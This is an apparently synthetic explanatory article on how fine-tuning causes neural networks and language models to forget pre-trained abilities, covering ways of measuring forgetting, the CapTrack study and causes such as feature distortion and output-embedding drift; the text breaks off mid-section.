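# How fine-tuning erodes pre-trained knowledge, and methods that keep a model close to its starting point

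## What is lost when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on a smaller, narrower set of examples to improve it at a particular job. It usually works, but it also tends to weaken abilities that the new examples do not exercise. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is abrupt and severe.

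Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, an image encoder paired with a text encoder, to match images with their captions, using 400 million captioned images from the internet. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, then fine-tuned the whole image encoder of a CLIP model on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs sorted into ten kinds of landscape. They measured accuracy before and after with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the encoder's frozen features. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 98.8% on EuroSAT but fell on all eight of the other image collections in the comparison, by 5.7 points on average. It fell from 86.7% to 78.4% on German traffic signs, and from 65.5% to 60.3% on house numbers photographed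 from the street.

### How the training works

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Today's leading models are pre-trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, and often apply reinforcement learning after that. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes this sequence as the modern norm.

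A chat model has been through several rounds of fine-tuning before any customer adds another. The starting model is the model just before a given round, whether it is a raw pre-trained network or already follows instructions. The new task is the job or data it is fine-tuned on in that round (many papers say "downstream task"). Forgetting means that, after the round, the model is worse at something outside the new task that the starting model could do.

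In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the usual objective for a language model as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an example answer and $\Phi$ is the full set of weights, which begin at their pre-trained values. In words: for each token of the example answer, raise the probability that the model gives it, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training a model to reproduce given answers like this is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Note that the sum runs over the new examples only. The model's probabilities for every other prompt are free to drift, so long as the example answers become likelier.

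Full fine-tuning of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, leaves behind a separate set of 175 billion weights for every task. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, mainly to avoid that cost. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is very small. Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant. A single attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million weights. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together have $2 \times 4 \times 12{,}288 = 98{,}304$ weights, about 1,500 times fewer. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's outputs before training are exactly those of the starting model. Subtracting $BA$ after training restores the original matrix.

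Freezing the pre-trained weights $W$ does not keep old knowledge safe in LoRA, because inputs pass through the sum $W + BA$, and the correction $BA$ acts on old questions as well as new ones. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) notes that researchers have observed forgetting under LoRA.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use example answers. The model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them (for example, a program might check the final number in a math problem), and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs sampled from the current model. SFT on a fixed set of answers is not on-policy, regardless of who or what wrote them.

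Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. For example, given the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might put probability 0.7 on Canberra, 0.2 on Sydney and 0.1 on Melbourne. SFT on one word sampled from the teacher would treat that word as the only right answer, whereas distillation trains the student on all three probabilities. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the full set of probabilities gives a less noisy training signal than single sampled words. In some versions, the student writes the text and a stronger teacher scores it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) says this requires a lot of computation. The teacher can also be the starting model itself, in which case distillation can be used to keep the student close to its starting point.

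Many remedies for forgetting add something to the basic fine-tuning procedure. A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that penalises changes from the starting model's weights, internal features or outputs. Replay mixes old data, or a substitute for it, into the new data.

### Putting a number on changed outputs

Anyone who wants to penalise a change in outputs has to measure it first, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

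$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The result is zero when the distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Take the Australian example again, this time with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as the starting model's probabilities for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Suppose that fine-tuning on something unrelated turns them into 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Then

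$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{start} \,\|\, \text{tuned}) = 0.7 \ln \tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.21 \text{ nats}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{start}) = 0.4 \ln \tfrac{0.4}{0.7} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx -0.224 + 0.458 + 0 \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

The order of the two models in the KL divergence hardly matters here, but in other cases it can matter a great deal. KL(start‖tuned) weights each word by the starting model's probability, so it grows without limit as fine-tuning pushes the probability of a word the starting model used regularly towards zero. KL(tuned‖start) gives that word almost no weight, but it is large when the tuned model has started using words that the starting model almost never produced.

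KL divergence measures how much a model's outputs have changed, whether or not the change makes them worse. In the example, the model's most likely answer changed from Canberra, which is right, to Sydney, which is wrong. Had the prompt been "The largest city in Australia is", the same shift would have corrected a mistake, and the divergence would still be 0.21 nats. Marek and colleagues nonetheless treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data. This makes sense as a safeguard, because if the outputs on a set of old data have not changed at all, performance on those data cannot have got worse.

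### Catastrophic interference

The problem is much older than large language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, in either order (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9), until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the corresponding sums with two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 trials.

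People forget more gradually than that. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network with nearly the same procedure and saw another collapse, which they named catastrophic interference. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in networks of various types and sizes.

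French attributes the problem to the shared weights that make such networks useful. Because a single set of weights stores everything, a network can generalise from one case to similar ones, but adjusting the weights for the new sums also changes its answers to the old ones. This is an example of the more general stability–plasticity problem, which is how a system can stay sensitive to new input without letting it disrupt what the system has already learned.

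Many researchers see this as an unavoidable trade-off between learning and retention. Marek and colleagues disagree, arguing that a network with enough spare capacity should be able to fit new data without changing its outputs on old data. The 1989 experiment does not contradict their argument, because the second round of training did not reward correct answers to the old sums.

Some early findings were more encouraging. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network that had apparently lost everything could often relearn it quickly, so part of the loss was shallow, though later work found cases where it was not. McRae and Hetherington found that in highly regular domains, pre-training on a random sample of the domain eliminated catastrophic interference. But pre-training on a large part of the internet has not solved the problem. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye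 and colleagues (2026) cite reports of forgetting in image classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and large language models.

### When nobody can list what the model had learned

McCloskey and Cohen could measure the forgetting exactly because they could test all 17 sums. The standard definitions similarly assume a finite list of tasks, with a test for each. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, take the change in test performance on each earlier task between the moment the model learned it and the end of training, then average these changes.

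A large pre-trained model comes with no such list. Mukhoti and colleagues contrast it with the older practice of pre-training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. After fine-tuning such a model on another task, an experimenter could run the ImageNet test again and measure how much performance had dropped. CLIP's training included no traffic-sign task that could be tested again in this way. The model learned whatever it could do with traffic signs by matching pictures to captions across 400 million pairs, and it learned an unknown number of other abilities the same way.

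The old data are also often out of reach, because they are massive and many developers keep them private. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, but not the text that Meta trained them on. Without the old data, researchers can't use the most obvious remedy, training on the old and new data together, or the most obvious test, measuring performance on the old data. They have to choose which abilities to test, so any figure for forgetting in a large model covers only some of what it could have lost. A model whose scores hold steady on ten benchmarks may still have lost an ability that nobody tested.

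Forgetting is a more pressing problem for large models than it was for small networks because large models are too expensive to pre-train again. In 1989 a researcher could retrain a network from scratch with all the sums mixed together. Developers of large models instead fine-tune existing ones, sometimes repeatedly, and each round risks erasing what earlier rounds added.

### Facts, robustness and default behaviour

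The most familiar loss is of facts and skills, as when a model stops giving the right capital city or can no longer sort a list. Palit and colleagues study the loss of facts using synthetic biographies of fictitious people, each with attributes such as a hometown and an employer. They know exactly which facts the model had learned, so they can check each one after training it on new people. Even then, a wrong answer does not show that the fact is gone. They note that other researchers have restored lost capabilities just by changing the prompt.

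Fine-tuning can reduce a model's robustness, meaning its accuracy on inputs that differ in style or source from the usual ones, even as accuracy on the new task rises. Without any further training, CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a lemon", and it classifies sketches and paintings this way far more accurately than ordinary ImageNet models do. Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using the ImageNet training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy across seven collections of altered or unusual images fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on artistic renditions, 3.8 on objects in varied scenes and 2.8 on sketches.

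In this experiment, only the classifier was new, and the image encoder was unchanged. A model can therefore lose robustness while its pre-trained features remain intact, and checking those features would not detect the loss. Robustness can also fall when the whole network is trained. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), four passes of fine-tuning raised a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 83% but lowered its average robustness from 72% to 69%. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, report that small changes in the training settings can shift robustness substantially, and that the best settings for robustness cannot be identified from accuracy on the new task.

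Default behaviour is what a model does when nobody specifies otherwise, such as which language it replies in, whether it follows an instruction or merely continues the text, and whether it refuses a dangerous request. Fine-tuning can change these defaults even if the model keeps all its knowledge and skills. For example, a chat model fine-tuned only on computer code might start answering ordinary questions in code, but still write good prose when a user insists on it. Marek and colleagues note that the damage from fine-tuning can extend to safety and alignment behaviour. Defaults matter a great deal there, because a model that can refuse a dangerous request but no longer does so unprompted offers little protection.

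It is also harder to say what counts as a loss here, because fine-tuning is often meant to change the model's defaults. Developers train models on instructions so that the models stop treating a question as text to continue. Wang and colleagues even class some forgetting as beneficial, such as when a person asks a developer to remove their private data from a model already trained on it.

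## How is forgetting measured?

Researchers mostly measure forgetting by tracking a model's loss on text similar to its pre-training data, averaging its scores on general benchmarks, fitting a linear probe to its features, or counting the questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning but now gets wrong. They can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which measure they use.

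### Loss on text like the pre-training data

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of some held-out text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pre-trained the small language model GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They then fine-tuned it on maths, instruction-following or code, and measured forgetting by the loss on held-out OpenWebText. One of their starting models had a loss of 3.010, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct next token.

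This measure needs no list of abilities and no answer key, which helps when nobody knows what the model had learned. But it is an average over tokens, so it can hide the loss of a rare fact. Suppose a fact comes up once in a thousand tokens, and fine-tuning cuts the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.09. The loss on that token rises by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, but the average rises by only 0.0023. A slight change in how the model predicts commas could raise the average by the same amount.

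Predicting existing text is also a different task from generating it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tests the two separately using an artificial language with a known grammar, in which fine-tuning keeps some rules and deletes others. One test uses sequences built entirely from deleted rules. Another checks whether the model can still interpret a context that uses deleted rules well enough to predict a continuation that follows the kept ones. The paper also checks the sequences the model generates and its hidden representations. It describes behaviour being suppressed quickly while representations drift slowly, so early in fine-tuning, measuring only generated text could show a much larger loss than measuring only representations.

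### Benchmark averages

The commonest approach is to run a set of general tests before and after. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, define one difference for learning and one for retention:

$$\Delta_L = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{tuned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{start}), \qquad \Delta_R = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{tuned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{start})$$

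$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the new task, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{prior}}$ is average accuracy across nine categories of older abilities, including code, mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. A negative $\Delta_R$ means forgetting.

In a plain average like this, a gain on one test cancels a loss on another. *InstructReplay* (2026) avoids that by counting only the declines. If $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ are the scores on benchmark $k$ before and after, its measure over five benchmarks is

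$$F = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} \max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

and it reports the largest single decline as well. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) goes further and leaves out any benchmark that improved. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, that meant dropping two of the seven commonsense and question-answering tests.

These choices can change the result a lot. Suppose a model's scores on five benchmarks change by −10, −2, 0, +4 and +8 points. The plain average shows no forgetting, the clipped average shows 2.4 points, the average without the improved benchmarks shows 4, and the largest decline is 10. All four numbers are correct, but one paper's 2.4 shouldn't be compared with another's 4. Formulas that count only declines are also biased, because scores vary by chance and the result will show slight forgetting even when the model has not changed.

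### Linear probes

Mukhoti and colleagues wanted to know what an image encoder could still recognise, whatever had happened to the classifier on top of it. Write $\mathcal{A}_{LP}(f, D)$ for the accuracy of a linear probe fitted to encoder $f$ with the labelled images of dataset $D$. Their measure is

$$\Delta_{LP}(D) = \mathcal{A}_{LP}(f_{\text{tuned}}, D) - \mathcal{A}_{LP}(f_{\text{start}}, D)$$

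where $D$ is not the new task. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means that training on the new task has helped with $D$. When there are several rounds of fine-tuning, they subtract the best probe accuracy that any earlier model in the sequence reached, so that forgetting something learned along the way also counts.

An alternative is zero-shot accuracy, which is how often CLIP classifies images correctly by comparing them with class names, without any training on $D$. CLIP picks the class whose text vector has the largest inner product with the image's vector, so the image and text encoders must be aligned. If fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, the image vectors can move away from the matching text vectors, lowering zero-shot accuracy even when the image vectors still separate the classes well.

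As an extreme example in two dimensions, let the text vector for "cat" be $(1,0)$ and the one for "dog" be $(0,1)$, with cat photos starting out near $(1,0)$ and dog photos near $(0,1)$. If fine-tuning swaps the two groups of photos, every cat photo scores higher with "dog" and every dog photo with "cat", so zero-shot accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. But a straight line still separates the two groups perfectly, so a new linear probe still gets 100%.

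The probe therefore measures what the features contain more accurately, but it is a worse test of the performance a user gets. Someone who classifies images by typing in class names has no labelled examples to fit a new classifier, so they experience the full drop to 0%.

Results also depend on which datasets are used to represent $D$. With ordinary full fine-tuning, Mukhoti and colleagues found an average loss of 11.1 points on eight other datasets after training on photos of house numbers, but only 1.6 points after training on photos of car models. When the new task was ImageNet, they left two of the usual datasets out of the average because ImageNet already includes all of their classes, so a gain on them would not have measured retention.

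### Counting answers one by one

A model's average test score can stay the same while its individual answers change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They give the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same questions, then separately measure the share of answers that go from right to wrong (forgetting) and the share that go from wrong to right (which they call backward transfer). The change in accuracy is the second share minus the first. A model that scores 70% both before and after fine-tuning might have answered the same questions correctly each time, or might have lost 30 correct answers per 100 questions and gained 30 others.

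The researchers compared the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, with the version trained to follow instructions. The figures below are percentage points on the test, corrected for guessing.

| Category | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 23.4 | 5.1 |
| Culture | 14.0 | 5.3 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics | 6.2 | 17.8 |
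| All categories | 8.0 | 8.9 |

Overall the model lost about as much as it gained. Part of that comes from gains in mathematics offsetting losses in knowledge, which a breakdown by subject would also have shown. But in liberal arts the losses and gains nearly cancel within a single category, and only the item-by-item count brings them out. (The category names need some care. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects.)

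The correction for guessing is there because a lucky guess that later turns unlucky looks exactly like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among $k$ options. If accuracy is $a$ before and $a'$ after, the share of questions it got right by luck at the start is $(1-a)/(k-1)$, and they subtract

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

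Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and that every change is a loss. Raw forgetting is 10%, the chance term is $\frac{0.2}{3} \times 0.3 = 2\%$, and 8% remains. (The paper says about 6% for this example, but its own formula gives 8%.)

The correction is probably too small. It treats the later error as independent of the earlier lucky guess, but a model is likely to guess at the same questions both times. On the same assumptions, an unchanged model that scores 80% knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses at the other 26.7%, getting a quarter of those right. If it guesses afresh the second time, three quarters of its lucky answers, or 5% of the whole test, go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3%. Such guessing could affect the results of Harmon and colleagues, who sampled the models' answers with some randomness. Even so, noise is unlikely to account for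 most of what they found. They suspect that INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model in their study, hardly differs from its starting model, and it lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4. That is far below 8, although a weaker model would guess more often.

The measured amount of forgetting also depends on whether losses are reported in points or as a share of starting accuracy. Instruction tuning cut the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy by 8.7 points in both language and liberal arts. But its starting accuracy, corrected the same way, was only 31.0% in language, compared with 65.3% in liberal arts, so it lost 28% of its starting accuracy in language and 13% in liberal arts. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also reports forgetting as a share, using the fraction of initially correct answers lost, and notes that this fraction can't be calculated from accuracy before and after.

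Item counts can overstate forgetting when the scoring program fails to find the model's answer. When Harmon and colleagues put questions to code-trained models in a chat format, the models often replied with code that obscured the answer, and the apparent forgetting was large. It was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples. Some other models fine-tuned on code answered with the number instead of the option's letter when the options were numbers. A strict scoring program marks that wrong, so the item is counted as forgotten.

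Some papers use "forgetting" for a different kind of flip, one that happens within the new task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning and counts the problems that it solved earlier in the run but now gets wrong. There were roughly 190, out of about 500 it had solved at some point. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) counts similar flips in image classifiers, and says this meaning and the older one "share a name and little else". Neither count directly measures what the model has lost outside the new task.

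### Why one setting is not enough

Any measure of forgetting means little without the score on the new task, because a model that is never fine-tuned forgets nothing. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes two extremes. Updating more weights, at a higher learning rate and for more steps, maximizes learning, while leaving the model unchanged prevents all forgetting. Every method has settings that move it between these extremes, so a method run with gentle settings will usually look better at preventing forgetting than one run with aggressive settings.

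Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools and compared two combinations of learning rate and batch size, both with ordinary SFT. The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points higher on the older abilities. A researcher who chose settings by new-task score alone, as is normal in fine-tuning, would have picked the more damaging run and might well have blamed SFT for the damage.

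The remedy is a trade-off curve. Liu and colleagues trained with each method at a range of learning rates, saved the model at several points during training, and plotted every saved model's retention against its new-task performance. The outer edge of a method's points is its curve, which many papers call a Pareto frontier. One method beats another outright if, for every model the second method produces, the first can produce one that is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much forgetting the user will accept.

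Plotting learning against forgetting across learning rates can overturn a conclusion about which method forgets less. In 2024 Biderman and colleagues reported that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced this result when they compared the methods using only the learning rate at which each learned best. When they included the other learning rates, they found, for each LoRA model, a fully fine-tuned model that had forgotten less and learned at least as much.

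Curves have weaknesses too. The outer edge consists of the best points out of many noisy ones, so a method that gets fifty tries will tend to look better than one that gets five. Someone also still has to choose one model to use. Joshi and colleagues suggest either maximising the sum $\Delta_L + \Delta_R$, or fixing the largest acceptable loss and maximising the gain within that limit. The plain sum gives a point of general ability the same weight as a point on the new task, which is arbitrary. *InstructReplay* also subtracts forgetting from learning, but it addresses this problem well by checking other weightings. It finds that its conclusions hold as long as a point of forgetting counts for more than 0.31 points of learning.

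### CapTrack

Most of the tests described so far check whether the model gets the right answer. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) adapts 28 existing benchmarks to measure much more of what users notice, and sorts the results into three groups. "Can" covers what a model can do when well prompted: knowledge, reasoning, using and staying faithful to the material it is given, and handling rewording, unfamiliar subjects and other languages. "Will" covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much ground it covers, and how long and heavily formatted its replies are. "How" covers how reliably it carries out instructions: output formats, tool use, long documents, citations and keeping to commitments over several turns.

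They tested seven models that already followed instructions: Qwen 3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. They trained each on legal data and, separately, on medical data. For instruction tuning (another name for SFT), they used 60,000 examples, half of them from the legal or medical domain. For preference optimisation, they used 126,000 examples, 40% of them from the domain. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

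All the results are percentages of the starting model's score. Thede and colleagues call a fall of 1% to 5% minor, up to 10% moderate, up to 20% major, and anything beyond that catastrophic. This puts accuracy, reply length and refusal rates on one scale but, as they acknowledge, makes the same point drop look less severe for models with higher starting scores. A five-point drop is moderate from a score of 80 (6%) and catastrophic from a score of 20 (25%).

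Narrower testing can miss forgetting. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.7% on a test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. The training brought little benefit on LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning tasks, where the model's score changed by less than 1% with every training method tested.

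Instruction tuning did the most damage, and the damage varied greatly by model family. These are average changes after instruction tuning on legal data:

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the expected content | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of replies | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

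Knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of mathematics and code, and held steady in Qwen. Multilingual robustness fell by as much as 29.4% in Llama but hardly changed in Gemma. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how much it forgot, except in citations, where smaller models lost more.

Preference optimisation caused much less forgetting than instruction tuning. To check whether different data explained this, Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. Average scores fell by 12.66% with instruction tuning and by 2.71% with preference optimisation. The gap is large, but it was measured at only one setting. Models trained with preference optimisation may also have forgotten less because they learned less, since equal learning rates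 do not guarantee equal learning and the paper does not report new-task gains for the matched runs. In the main runs, preference optimisation gained more on average than instruction tuning on LegalBench (about 4.3% against 2.3%), so learning less does not explain the lower forgetting there. On a medical test about cause and correlation, however, instruction tuning gained more for all seven models.

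Thede and colleagues tried two common remedies: LoRA at different ranks, and model merging, which combines the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the starting model. Neither avoided the trade-off, because a lower LoRA rank or a larger share of the starting model in the merge reduced both forgetting and the gain on legal tasks. Other merging formulas and LoRA learning rates gave the same pattern. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data did not reliably help either, since it improved some abilities and worsened others.

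This shows that changing either setting moves a model along a trade-off curve. It does not show whether LoRA's curve lies above or below that of full fine-tuning, because the comparisons include full fine-tuning only as a single reference point. The gains from ordinary instruction tuning were also small, at less than 2% on LegalBench for two of the three models in this part of the study.

### Should every change count as forgetting?

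Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, behaviour or reliability. Whether a change is harmful depends largely on who is judging. A lawyer may well prefer replies that are a third shorter and have fewer bullet points and emojis, but the scale classes that change as catastrophic. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in default behaviour can be good, bad or neutral depending on the use, and that a model often keeps its underlying abilities even when its defaults have changed a great deal.

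Their largest figure is a 54.9% drop in Gemma's compliance with underspecified requests after instruction tuning. To build this test, they cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts that ended in a question, which removed the question. They then counted how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. A helpful assistant would point out that the question is missing, so a lower score does not clearly mean that the model got worse. Refusing is arguably better than making something up.

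*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues from theory that any valid measure of forgetting should capture the loss of learned information and distinguish it from a drop in accuracy or a justified change in the model's predictions. By this standard, a model can forget without scoring lower on any test, and its answers can change even if it has forgotten nothing. The principle is sound but hard to apply to a large language model, because every practical measure has to infer what information the model holds from its outputs or features.

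For most purposes, a simpler test is to ask the fine-tuned model explicitly for the old behaviour. If it can still write a long, well-formatted reply on request, its habits have changed but it has not forgotten how. If it fails a Swahili maths problem it used to solve, and no reasonable prompt brings the answer back, that is forgetting. Refusing dangerous requests is an exception, because people are protected by what the model does by default. After preference optimisation on legal data, Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, which is a loss even if the model can still refuse when told to.

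## Why does training on new data damage old abilities, and when is it worst?

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) writes the ideal fine-tuning objective as a sum of two losses, one for the new task and one for general abilities:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{new}}}\left[L(y \mid x;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{general}}}\left[L(y \mid x;\theta)\right]$$

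Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on the new data. Because old and new abilities share weights, an update that improves the new answers usually changes some old ones too, and the loss does not penalise that change.

A model with two weights can show the problem. It outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and starts with both weights at 1, so for the old input $(1,1)$ it gives the right answer, 2. A developer then fine-tunes it on one new example, where the input $(1,0)$ should give 3. The squared error is $(w_1-3)^2$, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now gets the new example right, but for the old input it gives $3+1=4$ instead of 2.

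Weights of $(3,-1)$ would have got both the old and the new answer right, and training missed them only because nothing in the loss favoured them. If the model also had to keep giving 1 for the input $(0,1)$, no pair of weights would satisfy all three requirements, and it would have to get something wrong. So a model can forget because the loss doesn't account for old answers, or because no weights can fit both the old answers and the new ones.

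### Feature distortion

To adapt an image model to new categories, developers usually put a new output layer with random weights on top of the pre-trained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can damage good features. The random layer makes large errors at first, which produce large gradients, and full fine-tuning uses these to change the features as well as the output layer. In the paper's linear analysis, the features change only in the directions that the new examples cover, so they become inconsistent with each other.

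The two-input model can show this too if we split its weights into features $b_1$ and $b_2$ and an output weight $v$, so that it outputs $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$. Suppose the right answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pre-training has produced ideal features, $b_1=b_2=1$, so setting $v=2$ would make the model correct on every input. Fine-tuning starts with $v=0$, and every new example is the input $(1,0)$ with the answer 2.

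Full fine-tuning in very small steps raises $v$ and $b_1$ together, keeping $b_1^2 - v^2$ at its initial value of 1, until $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. Their product is then 2, so the model gets the new example right. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the model outputs about 1.25 for the input $(0,1)$, where the right answer is 2. Training only $v$ would have raised it to 2 and given the right answer for both inputs.

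The remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the error is already zero when the second stage begins, so the features don't change. Kumar and colleagues tried this on six image-classification tasks, with ten further test sets of images that differed from the training images. For instance, one model was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

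| Method | Accuracy on the same kind of images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat training the output layer alone on only two of the ten shifted test sets, and both closely replicate the original data. Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. Full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for the output layer alone, even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate using accuracy on the shifted images.

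They also tested the explanation directly by measuring how far features moved on an animal-classification task. Training the output layer first reduced the movement to about a twentieth, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that full fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones. It did, but only slightly (0.0188 against 0.0167).

These experiments measured robustness on the new task, not performance on unrelated tasks. The cause also applies only to models that get a new output layer. A language model fine-tuned to write text normally keeps its pre-trained output layer, so training that layer first is not an obvious remedy for chat models, whose output layer has a different weakness.

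### Tokens that are missing from the new data

A language model's output layer holds one vector, called an output embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores each token $t$ by taking the inner product of the token's vector $w_t$ and the model's internal state $h$, then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that when the new data uses a very different vocabulary, much of the forgetting comes from the vectors of tokens that rarely or never appear in that data.

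Researchers trained language models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much the loss rose on English and code. They then repeated the training with different groups of weights frozen. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without making the models worse at learning Korean. Freezing the corresponding weights in the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, made almost no difference to the forgetting. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4% to 12.3% of it.

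The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's output vector explains why these vectors move:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \left(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)h$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Training pulls the vector for $t$ towards $h$ when $t$ is correct, and otherwise pushes it away with a strength proportional to $p_t$. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is never correct, so every update pushes its vector away from $h$.

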